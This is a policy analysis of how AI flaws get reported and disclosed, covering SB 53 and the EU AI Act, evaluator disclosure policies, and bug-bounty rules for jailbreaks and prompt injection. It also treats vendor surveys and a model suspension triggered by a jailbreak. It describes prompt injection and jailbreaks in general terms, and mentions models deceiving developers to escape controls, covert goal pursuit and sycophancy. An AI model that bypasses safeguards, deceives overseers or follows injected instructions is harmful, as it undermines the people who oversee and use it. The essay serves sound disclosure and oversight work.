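California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four types of incident the law defines require actual harm, such as injuries after someone steals a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

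A test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon fits none of the four kinds of incident in the definition. Members of the public can use the state's reporting system, but only for incidents that meet that same definition. Employees who work on these risks can report somewhat more, because SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even before anyone has been harmed. Independent researchers do not have that protection.

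The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A capability that nobody has misused does not count as an incident, but companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for such models should still include it in the risk reports they give the AI Office.

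| Reporting route | Does a capability that has harmed no one count? | Can an outside finder use it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: critical safety incidents | Not by itself | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |
| SB 53: regular summaries of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Yes, if the company's assessment covers it | No |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | No | No, the duty falls on the provider |
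| EU code of practice: model risk reports | Yes | No, though outside test results may inform them |
| EU AI Act: alerts from the scientific panel | Yes | Only by persuading the panel |

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel is the closest match in either law to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted, though nobody has to pass an outsider's finding to it. The California routes may not last. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

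### Too many reports

A broad duty to report could bury serious findings, because companies that fear punishment for missing something may report everything. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the US hotline for child sexual abuse material, as a recent example of the problems such a duty can cause. Companies could also hold back findings that might fall outside the law's protections.

The researchers planned for 100 to 1,000 reports a year and an annual budget of $8 million, which would pay for 15 staff. At 1,000 reports, each person would have about 67 a year, more than one a week, while the office also ran secure systems and supported the working groups. That workload is manageable if the reports are routine test results, but not if many are disputed biological claims. Gold Eagle may face similar problems. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have enough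 funded analysts for a program of that size, and reports could wait weeks or months for review.

Clear thresholds would help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting CISA's method of sorting software flaws by the response they need, from tracking to immediate action. They note that people would first have to agree on what the labels mean, since one agency might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths and another only if it could cause a thousand. A high threshold could also miss danger that builds up through many small improvements, which is why several of the experts they interviewed wanted continuous monitoring.

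### Leaks and offensive use

A collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would attract attackers, as a collection of jailbreaks would, but many of the reports would stay dangerous for longer than jailbreaks do. For example, a report that a downloadable model can help with weapons may still be useful to an attacker years later.

The best protection is to keep the most dangerous material out of the reports. O'Brien and colleagues would have the coordinator collect only what it needs to choose the right working group. Hersman relies more on clearances and classified computers, and she would have companies share high-risk prompts and answers. This could improve her center's analysis, but a break-in would do more harm.

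Governments may also want to use a capability themselves. The NSA, which decides what models the June 2026 order covers, defends US networks and breaks into foreign ones. It has kept software flaws secret for its own use before. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the agency, and criminals and hostile states used one of them, EternalBlue, in damaging attacks around the world.

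The law is stricter for biological weapons because the United States has joined the treaty that bans them. For cyber capabilities, finders would have to trust the agencies to show restraint. Hersman would keep her center separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, but would bring in analysts from the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. O'Brien and colleagues suggest agreements that limit how agencies use reports, as far as the law allows. Their plan also has finders tell both the coordinator and the model's developer, so an agency could not hide the capability from the developer. The agency could still delay telling other companies or foreign governments.

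### Finders outside the United States

O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States and left other countries for later research. A British academic could report a finding to the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with CAISI. A researcher in a country without such an institute would have to contact a foreign government or the developer, and might reasonably fear that sending weapons-related findings abroad would break export laws.

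Companies and governments face the same legal problem. Hersman warns that a company can face civil and criminal penalties for transmitting controlled information, which makes silence the safer choice. She suggests links between national bodies instead of one international center, which might later extend to the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This arrangement would leave out China and its open-weight developers, as well as many countries that would need to respond if someone used a model to start an epidemic.

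### When a warning leads to a shutdown

A company may keep quiet if it expects officials to overreact. That fear became more realistic in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline for more than two weeks because of a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Hersman calls the handling of the case a "pickup game", with both sides inventing rules as they went.

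Her solution is to bar officials from using shared findings for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and to reduce companies' legal liability when they report in good faith. But if officials learn that a model is giving someone usable help with a weapon, they can hardly leave the model online to encourage future reports. The protection would have to rule out punishment but allow emergency action. For instance, reporting a capability would not lead to a fine, but officials could still restrict a model if a finding met a published threshold and independent specialists confirmed it. Companies and finders would then know before reporting what the government might do.

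## Outside evaluators who decide what to publish

Outside evaluators are people or organizations that test models made by others. They can publish a flaw that a developer might prefer never to announce or a government might classify, unless a contract forbids it. Some are academics who use a product as any customer would. Others are nonprofits or companies that developers invite to test a model before release.

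Outside evaluators have two main reasons to keep the decision about what to publish. Developers can ignore a private email more easily than a news story, and people need to know which products have flaws that affect them. A clinic choosing between two chatbots would want to know if one of them often agrees with patients who plan to stop their medication, without waiting six months for the developer to retrain the model.

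### The face analysis audits

The best evidence that publicity works comes from *Gender Shades* and its follow-up. For the first audit, Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, because existing test sets contained too few women and darker-skinned people. In May 2017 they ran the photographs through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They needed no special access because they used the services as a paying developer would.

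The researchers borrowed their disclosure procedure from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. On December 19, 2017, they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, along with a publication date. The *New York Times* covered the study 52 days later, on February 9, 2018, and linked to the full version, which named all three.

Each company then released a new version of its service. IBM took 66 days from the private notice, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the following year. They used the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company. For each service, they compared the error rates of the groups for which it worked worst and best:

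| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

The three companies had received both a private warning and public criticism, while Amazon and Kairos had received neither, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the criticism. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving at their own pace. Still, none of the three companies released its new version before the *Times* article. Even a 60-day embargo would have ended before IBM released its version, and about four months before the other two released theirs.

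The improvements may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several face analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task that researchers had publicly audited. A company that expects another audit has a reason to fix whatever the last one measured. Evaluators can counter this by changing their tests and keeping some questions private.

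IBM's figures show why outsiders should control the analysis as well as the announcement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women in its version of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, which left out many of the difficult photographs.

### Transluce's policy

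Evidence of bias is safe to publish, but evaluators of language models also find jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, and they need rules for disclosing them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, published its rules as the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026.

The policy divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

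- People widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious users could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This category covers ordinary software security holes and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Transluce classifies most other problems with models' behavior and safeguards, from sycophancy and deception to hate speech, as behavioral flaws. It uses that term more broadly than usual, since a minor jailbreak can count as a behavioral flaw.

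Transluce will generally tell the affected developer about a security vulnerability first. If the product is already public, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after that notice before publishing. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The limit falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's current 90. Transluce sets no deadline for unreleased models.

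Transluce does not promise developers advance notice of behavioral flaws. It decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable waiting period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. To judge the last of these, it considers whether publicity would help people choose safer products without giving much help to malicious users.

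The policy also has exceptions. Transluce can withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, and can give developers more detail than it gives the public. It can also withhold some of its attack prompts to test later whether a fix works on prompts the developer has never seen.

Transluce says it "may" give no notice to developers that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy. Skipping notice does the public little harm when the finding is about sycophancy, but with a universal jailbreak it would leave the developer unprepared while people kept using the jailbreak to get harmful answers. Transluce remains free to give notice in these cases, and for dangerous jailbreaks it should normally warn even a hostile company.

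### Three findings under the policy

Suppose Transluce finds that a popular chatbot is three times as likely as its competitors to endorse users' plans to stop taking prescribed medicine. This is sycophancy, so Transluce would judge it case by case. The developer would probably have to retrain the model, and might not finish within any reasonable waiting period. Attackers would gain almost nothing from the finding, while patients and clinics could switch to another chatbot. All three factors favor publishing quickly.

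A short notice period before publication could still be useful, because evaluators make mistakes. The developer might point out that Transluce had tested an old version or an unusual setting. A week would be enough for such corrections, and Transluce could publish on the planned date even if the developer disagreed with the results.

If Transluce found a universal jailbreak that worked on two companies' hosted models, it would generally tell both companies first and publish within 60 days. If it suspected that the jailbreak also worked on a third company's model, it could share the details with that company too, though the policy does not require this. The report could include how often the jailbreak worked and how each company responded, but leave out the prompts.

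If one of the companies had done nothing by the 60-day limit, Transluce could not grant it an extension under the good-faith rule, but it could still withhold the dangerous details under the information-hazard exception. It would then have to decide whether even a general announcement was too risky. The working prompts should stay private either way, so the deadline pressures a company mainly through the prospect of an embarrassing announcement.

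The policy fits least well when an open-weight model can help someone make a CBRN weapon. Nobody can patch downloaded copies, so the finding may fail the requirement for a feasible fix. It also isn't a typical behavioral flaw, since the model may be answering accurately. The information-hazard exception applies more clearly because it covers specific details that would enable someone to produce dangerous CBRN materials. Transluce says the exception applies especially to models whose flaws nobody can feasibly patch.

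Transluce would probably withhold the details, but the policy gives it little guidance on whom to tell. Transluce could warn the developer, which might change its next release, and companies that host the model, which could add filters or remove it. The policy does not mention governments, DNA sellers or health agencies, the groups that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to reach, though Transluce remains free to contact them. It would be better to choose a government contact before finding something dangerous.

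### The AEF-1 standard and two other evaluators

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, released the standard on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy that covers vulnerabilities they discover during their independent evaluations.

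A public policy lets developers know what to expect and outsiders check whether an evaluator treats a friendly company more gently than others. Evaluators who support AEF-1 can still make quite different choices. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, helped develop the standard and has adopted it, but its published practices contain no 60-day limit and focus more on who controls the text of a report.

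SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so they can identify confidential business information for removal, but developers cannot remove unfavorable results. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous information, which it identifies by using an established set of biology questions that models should refuse, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both. Whenever it removes material, it tells readers whether the omission affects the conclusions, which is valuable because they otherwise couldn't tell.

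Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, is more cautious. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it describes "differential publishing", which means sharing each project more or less widely depending on the benefits and risks. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so.

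| | Transluce | SecureBio | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Publish security vulnerabilities after notice; decide case by case on behavioral flaws | Publish its own report where disclosure is appropriate | Keep a project private until there is a case for sharing it |
| Developer's role before publication | Usually gets notice of security vulnerabilities | Sees the report and can identify business secrets | Not specified |
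| Deadline | Usually 60 days for security vulnerabilities in public products | None stated | None stated |
| What the evaluator may withhold | Hazardous details, some test prompts and personal information | Hazardous details and protected intellectual property | Sensitive information |

Apollo's approach is sensible for work that could reveal how to make a model more dangerous, but applying it to work on sycophancy or bias would make publication harder without protecting anyone. Transluce handles that difference better by using two categories, although much depends on which one it chooses for a difficult case.

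### How legal risk affects notice

An evaluator who warns a developer about a jailbreak identifies themselves and may also admit to breaking the developer's terms of service. The company can then ban their account or threaten a lawsuit before the results come out. Publishing first avoids that risk but gives the company no time to prepare. Weak legal protection can therefore discourage the private reporting that developers want.

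The common ban on automated data collection particularly hampers evaluators, who may need to send thousands of prompts to measure a failure rate. Staff at HackerOne, the bug bounty company, want the US Justice Department to extend its protections for good-faith security research to good-faith AI research, and they support exempting such work from copyright restrictions (Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*).

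Developers can offer some protection themselves through a safe harbor, which is a well-established idea in software. Bugcrowd's 2014 template, which the disclose.io project quotes in *a sourced history of the terms*, committed a company to "not pursue or support any legal action" against researchers who followed its guidelines. Companies still choose which research to protect, and Anthropic's safe harbor may not cover jailbreaks. One company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other developers whose models have the same flaw.

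State laws have done little to fill this gap. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026), Disclose.io reviewed ten state AI bills, four of them already law. None of them regulates researchers or makes them liable, but none contains a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

Disclose.io worries that cautious companies may refuse more requests that look like hacking, because most of the bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks such as major cyberattacks. It presents this as an inference and notes that companies already refused such requests before lawmakers drafted the bills. It is mainly concerned about researchers who use a model to test other systems. The same caution could also affect evaluators who test the model itself, because their prompts may look much like an attacker's.

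The review recommends the wording of Connecticut's law to other states. The law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or goes beyond what was authorized, so a test with the owner's permission doesn't count as one. That would help a security firm with a signed contract. It would be less useful to an uninvited evaluator, because the developer's terms don't authorize the test. An uninvited evaluator needs a rule that protects good-faith testing even when the company objects, and none of the ten bills provides one. Possessing hazardous material can create further legal risks that a promise from the developer may not remove.

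### More access, more contracts

An evaluator can avoid much of this legal risk by working with the developer's permission. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators see how they train, test and release models, with access similar to employees'. These "embedded evaluators" work inside the company and could discover problems that no customer would see.

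Outside evaluators would have to sign contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contracts include legal protections, a safe harbor, and rules on access, security and conflicts of interest. It warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

Transluce's policy includes a provision for this problem but does not solve it. When Transluce has privileged access, a non-disclosure agreement or other terms may prevent it from following its usual practices. In that case, it promises to try in good faith to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. The 60-day limit may therefore not apply to the evaluations that reveal the most. Developers' bounty programs already restrict what testers may disclose, and embedded evaluators could face similar restrictions.

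An open letter from the Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to accept evaluators who keep full editorial control. An evaluator should settle editorial control before starting work, while it can still refuse the job. At a minimum, the contract should let the evaluator publish its overall conclusion on a fixed date and say whether the company required any cuts. The company could still check the draft for trade secrets and hazardous details.

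### Who holds evaluators to account

A weakness of leaving the decision to evaluators is that nobody elected them and they have their own interests. An alarming result brings press coverage and can attract donors, so an evaluator may be tempted to publish too early or exaggerate. Transluce decides for itself whether a finding is a behavioral flaw and whether publication would do more harm than good, and its policy gives developers and the public no way to appeal.

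Evaluators may also be too gentle. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and former jobs. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1 don't cover pending job offers or recent employment, and allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard can't remove the pressure on evaluators who hope a company will invite them back.

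These ties do not prove that any evaluator has softened a report, and Bak-Coleman's main illustration is fictional, but his point about future access is persuasive. SecureBio and Apollo both refuse payment that depends on their results, which prevents a company from buying a particular conclusion but still leaves it free to hire a different evaluator next time.

An evaluator that relies on donations and tests public products has more reason to exaggerate, while one that relies on invitations has more reason to stay quiet. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, so readers need to know who paid for an evaluation, what access the evaluator had and whether it hopes to work with the company again.

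Making evaluators easier to check is a better answer to their conflicts of interest than returning the decision to developers, who have a larger conflict because they sell the product under test. In its letter, the Forum recommends that companies bring in several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind. For an ordinary behavioral flaw, an evaluator can also publish enough of its method for others to repeat the test, as *Gender Shades* did.

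Evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they test is harder to fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide independent funding to reduce that dependence. The accrediting body would also need protection from industry influence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

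The public cannot repeat a test when the evaluator has withheld the evidence as hazardous. The evaluator could instead let one or two independent specialists review the decision to withhold in confidence. Each year it could also publish how often it withheld details, extended a deadline or skipped notice to a developer. Those figures would reveal little to an attacker and would show whether exceptions had become normal practice.

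## Do jailbreaks and harmful outputs count as reportable flaws?

FLARE-AI defines flaws broadly enough to include jailbreaks and harmful answers, but many developers exclude both from their disclosure programs. A developer may therefore not want a report even if the finder has followed a careful disclosure policy. These developers' rules often combine the separate decisions of whether to accept a report, investigate it and pay for it.

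### Google's case for product feedback

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

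In October 2025 Google moved these rewards into a separate AI program that pays up to $20,000. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. An attack can still qualify because of its effects, such as changing a victim's account or leaking private data.

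Google wants people to report harmful content through the feedback tools in its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that these tools record details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams use to diagnose the behavior and plan long-term training for the whole model.

Outsiders often cannot supply this information, as the hidden filter setting at the DEF CON trial showed. But a developer can collect it without a feedback button. In its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft tells finders to type a short command into the chat, which gives them a conversation ID to put in their report.

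### The critics' reply

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after developers have seen only a few examples.

This argument draws on *Rapid Response* (2024), which generates many variations of a few observed jailbreaks and uses them to train a filter. On the researchers' own benchmark, the filter substantially reduced the success of both the kinds of jailbreak it had seen and kinds it had not, but it also refused somewhat more harmless requests. The critics have ties to this work. Barton-Cooper's employer, MATS, helped fund one of the researchers, and staff at Gleave's FAR.AI helped with computing. However, the code is public, and Anthropic's later test on its own filters also found a large drop in successful attacks, with more harmless questions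 blocked.

Google and its critics are partly talking about different repairs. Training a model not to give dangerous answers can take a long time, while a developer can update a separate filter within days. A new filter will not stop every future jailbreak, so Google may well be right that a complete fix is impossible. But software companies never run out of bugs either, and they still fix the ones people report, so this is a weak reason to refuse reports.

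Google's point about a user's own session applies when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when someone gets it to help with weapons, because that user is the attacker and the people at risk are outside the session.

Duplicate reports are hard to spot, but this is mainly a problem for paying rewards, and some buyers still set a price. 0DIN runs a bounty program that covers many companies' models, and its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards. This shows that a program can treat jailbreaks as individual reports, but not that developers fix them afterwards.

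Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". It gave no acknowledgment and no way to track the report. Another was a form for unlawful content, with a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither had a place to explain the jailbreak method as opposed to the answer it produced. Such tools may work well for counting rude or biased answers across many users, but reporting a universal jailbreak requires describing the method to someone who can ask the finder questions.

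### How 264 vendors treat AI flaws

Piao and colleagues studied how widely companies share Google's position. They took companies from nine lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market research firm, including lists of model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Removing duplicates left 264 vendors. They searched for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

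A study of 264 vendors found no reporting channel for 96 of them, or 36 percent. The other 168 had at least a contact address, but only 48 vendors, 18 percent of the full sample, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

The researchers divided the AI passages from those 48 vendors' policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same random sample of 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The first author then coded the rest alone.

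They also counted how often policies listed each type of AI vulnerability as in or out of scope:

| Type of finding | Mentions in scope | All mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
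| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false or invented answers) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17 percent for hallucination, but its counts of one acceptance and six exclusions make 14 percent. The paper also gives both 42 and 45 percent for harmful output, and the counts support 45.

These percentages are shares of policy mentions, not of vendors. The 27 percent for jailbreaks represents at most three of the 264 vendors, about 1 percent, that expressly accept them. Most of the others never mention jailbreaks. Because there are so few mentions, changing one of the eight exclusions to an acceptance would raise the share from 27 to 36 percent.

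The 45 percent figure for harmful output may overstate how open vendors are, because the category combines harmful text with insecure output, which can include ordinary security problems where software uses a model's output without checking it. Piao and colleagues also estimate that only 5 percent of vendors accept reports about discrimination, toxicity and misinformation.

Eight vendors justified exclusions in their policies by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems with reproducing the result, and four considered the risk low. Only two argued that a patch was impossible, although Google's similar argument that jailbreaks can never be fully fixed has attracted much attention.

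### Three vendor profiles

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive:** 46 vendors, or 17 percent, explain how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of them actively encourage such reports, 29 add AI flaws to their ordinary rules, and eight send finders to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent:** 115 vendors, or 44 percent, have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to cover AI flaws.
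- **Restrictive:** 103 vendors, or 39 percent, comprise the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

The labels describe how clear a vendor's rules are more than how much it accepts. Google and Meta are among the nine active supporters, although neither accepts jailbreaks in its bug bounty. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, a coding tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

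Only 8 percent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of data science and machine learning platforms. Companies that build apps on someone else's model may be unable to fix flaws in that model, so Piao and colleagues want them to forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use.

### Comparison with incidents and research

The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents (319 in one passage of the paper) from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 26 percent of these incidents and misinformation for 15 percent, but few vendors accept flaws in these areas as reportable.

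The research sample started with 359 papers from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Removing work on other subjects, such as using AI to detect attacks, left 260. Like the vendors' policies, these papers concentrated on technical attacks, partly because research on discrimination or psychological harm usually appears outside security conferences. The incident database has a different bias, since it depends heavily on news reports and can miss security holes that companies fix quietly.

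Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors addressed AI flaws later than researchers did and later than public incidents appeared. In their clearest example, researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor expressly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Policy changes also came later overall. 70 percent of the AI mentions in policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45 percent of the incidents and 46 percent of the papers.

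The evidence is less clear for language models. The software company Asana accepted prompt injection reports in March 2020 according to one passage of the paper, and in June 2020 according to another. Both dates look too early, because security researchers only began using the term in 2022. If the date is wrong, the paper's main example of a vendor responding quickly to this kind of flaw is wrong too.

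The comparison can show when companies added AI flaws to their public rules, but not when they began fixing those flaws, because a vendor may already have accepted such reports under a general policy or found the flaws through its own tests. It also does not show that earlier rules would have prevented any of the incidents, because nobody knows how many of the underlying problems outsiders had found beforehand.

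### Developers' rules in late 2026

The study covers policy changes up to August 2025. Since then OpenAI has widened its rules, while Google and Meta have changed little.

| Developer | Where a finder can report a jailbreak | Can the report earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Feedback tools in its products | No |
| Meta | Feedback channels outside the bug bounty | No |
| SpaceXAI | Email to its safety team | No |
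| Microsoft | Its security portal, as a content issue | No, under the Copilot bounty |
| OpenAI | A private program for biology; its public safety program in exceptional cases | Yes, if accepted |

Meta limits reports about its language models to privacy and security issues, such as the extraction of training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* described the same limit in July 2025 and noted that Google excluded jailbreaks.

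OpenAI used to reason much as Google does. It told finders in its 2024 bug bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injections that make an AI agent leak a user's data or take a harmful action, if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to confirm but excludes some serious attacks. For example, an injection that works one time in five would still succeed about 200 times if an attacker reached 1,000 users.

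Jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's public program, but the company may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. It has also made its private biology bounty permanent. OpenAI now appears to accept that some model safety problems can be reported and fixed individually, even if most cannot.

Microsoft investigates some harmful outputs but normally pays no bounty for reports of them. In its classifications for AI systems, it gives security vulnerabilities a severity rating but judges content issues only as in or out of scope for investigation. Content issues include hate speech, unfair treatment and help with CBRN weapons. Finders can report them through the same portal as security flaws by selecting "AI derived harm". The portal does not accept child sexual abuse material, which Microsoft directs to other channels.

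Microsoft's approach is a better compromise than sending everything to a feedback button. A company can have good reasons not to pay for thousands of similar jailbreaks and still want to hear about the one that gives useful help with a weapon. The approach still leaves a gap, because Microsoft tells finders to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose public program excludes most jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot also may not know whether the weakness is in the model or in Microsoft's product.

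Microsoft and OpenAI discount harmful information that is easy to find elsewhere, as did a 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Microsoft, for example, covers CBRN content only if it includes information not readily available to the public. A rule like this can exclude trivial jailbreaks without excluding every jailbreak.

Accepting more reports also creates more review work. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software, after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Those reports were about software bugs, but people can also generate jailbreak prompts automatically. A developer could reduce the work by asking reporters to provide a success rate and several different harmful requests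 before a person reviews the report.

### The unanswered report to SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model issues from its bounty and gives finders an email address instead. The company listed that address for jailbreaks and prompt injections in a contact file for security researchers, and it promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously". Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 jailbreak report to that address and received only an automated reply.

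This is a single case, told by the person who sent the report, who now argues for a different system. He and Gleave do not mention a response from the company or an outside check of the exchange, and they do not say whether the jailbreak still worked later. SpaceXAI may have read the email and fixed the problem without answering. Still, the case shows that a finder can use the official address and learn nothing about the result.

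Piao and colleagues cite an earlier disclosure with a similar outcome. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson reported that invisible characters could be used to manipulate several companies' language systems. They received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Two accounts from frustrated finders cannot show how often companies ignore reports, because people whose reports lead to a quick fix have less reason to write about them.

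### Data that could settle the dispute

Developers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how many reports of each type (jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful outputs and hallucinations) they received, confirmed and fixed, and how long the fixes took. They would also need to retest each fix about a month later with the original prompt and new variations, and measure how many more harmless requests the model refused.

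Comparable figures already exist for ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, says that one program, Patch the Planet, had reported 2,118 software flaws by November 2026, of which 506 (24 percent) had been fixed. It also found that the chance of a fix appears to depend on how the report reaches the code's owner. Whether a jailbreak gets fixed could likewise depend on whether it is reported through a feedback button or to a security team.

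In a Google publication, Brown and Jaycox wrote that about one in six of more than 140 reports on the company's generative AI products led to a fix or other protective step, similar to the rate across its wider bounty program. But jailbreaks were out of scope for the AI reports, so the figure can't be used to judge whether they are harder to fix. Google planned to give researchers grants to study jailbreaks, including how to classify their impact and recognize duplicates.

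A developer could also test this directly by sending half of a set of low-risk jailbreaks through its feedback tool and half to a staffed inbox, then comparing the fixes. If the fixes were equally good, Google's preference for product feedback would look reasonable. If they stopped only the exact prompts in the reports, that would support Google's view that individual jailbreak reports have limited value. But if the inbox produced faster fixes that also blocked new variations, without many more refusals of harmless requests, developers would have little reason to keep excluding jailbreaks.

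## Who judges how serious a finding is

A developer that accepts jailbreak reports still has to decide which ones need an immediate fix. In June 2026, apparently working from the same report, Anthropic considered a finding minor while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. As a result, Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for 19 days. The two sides had no agreed standard for judging how serious the finding was.

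### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets past only the extra blocking is unlikely to produce dangerous answers.

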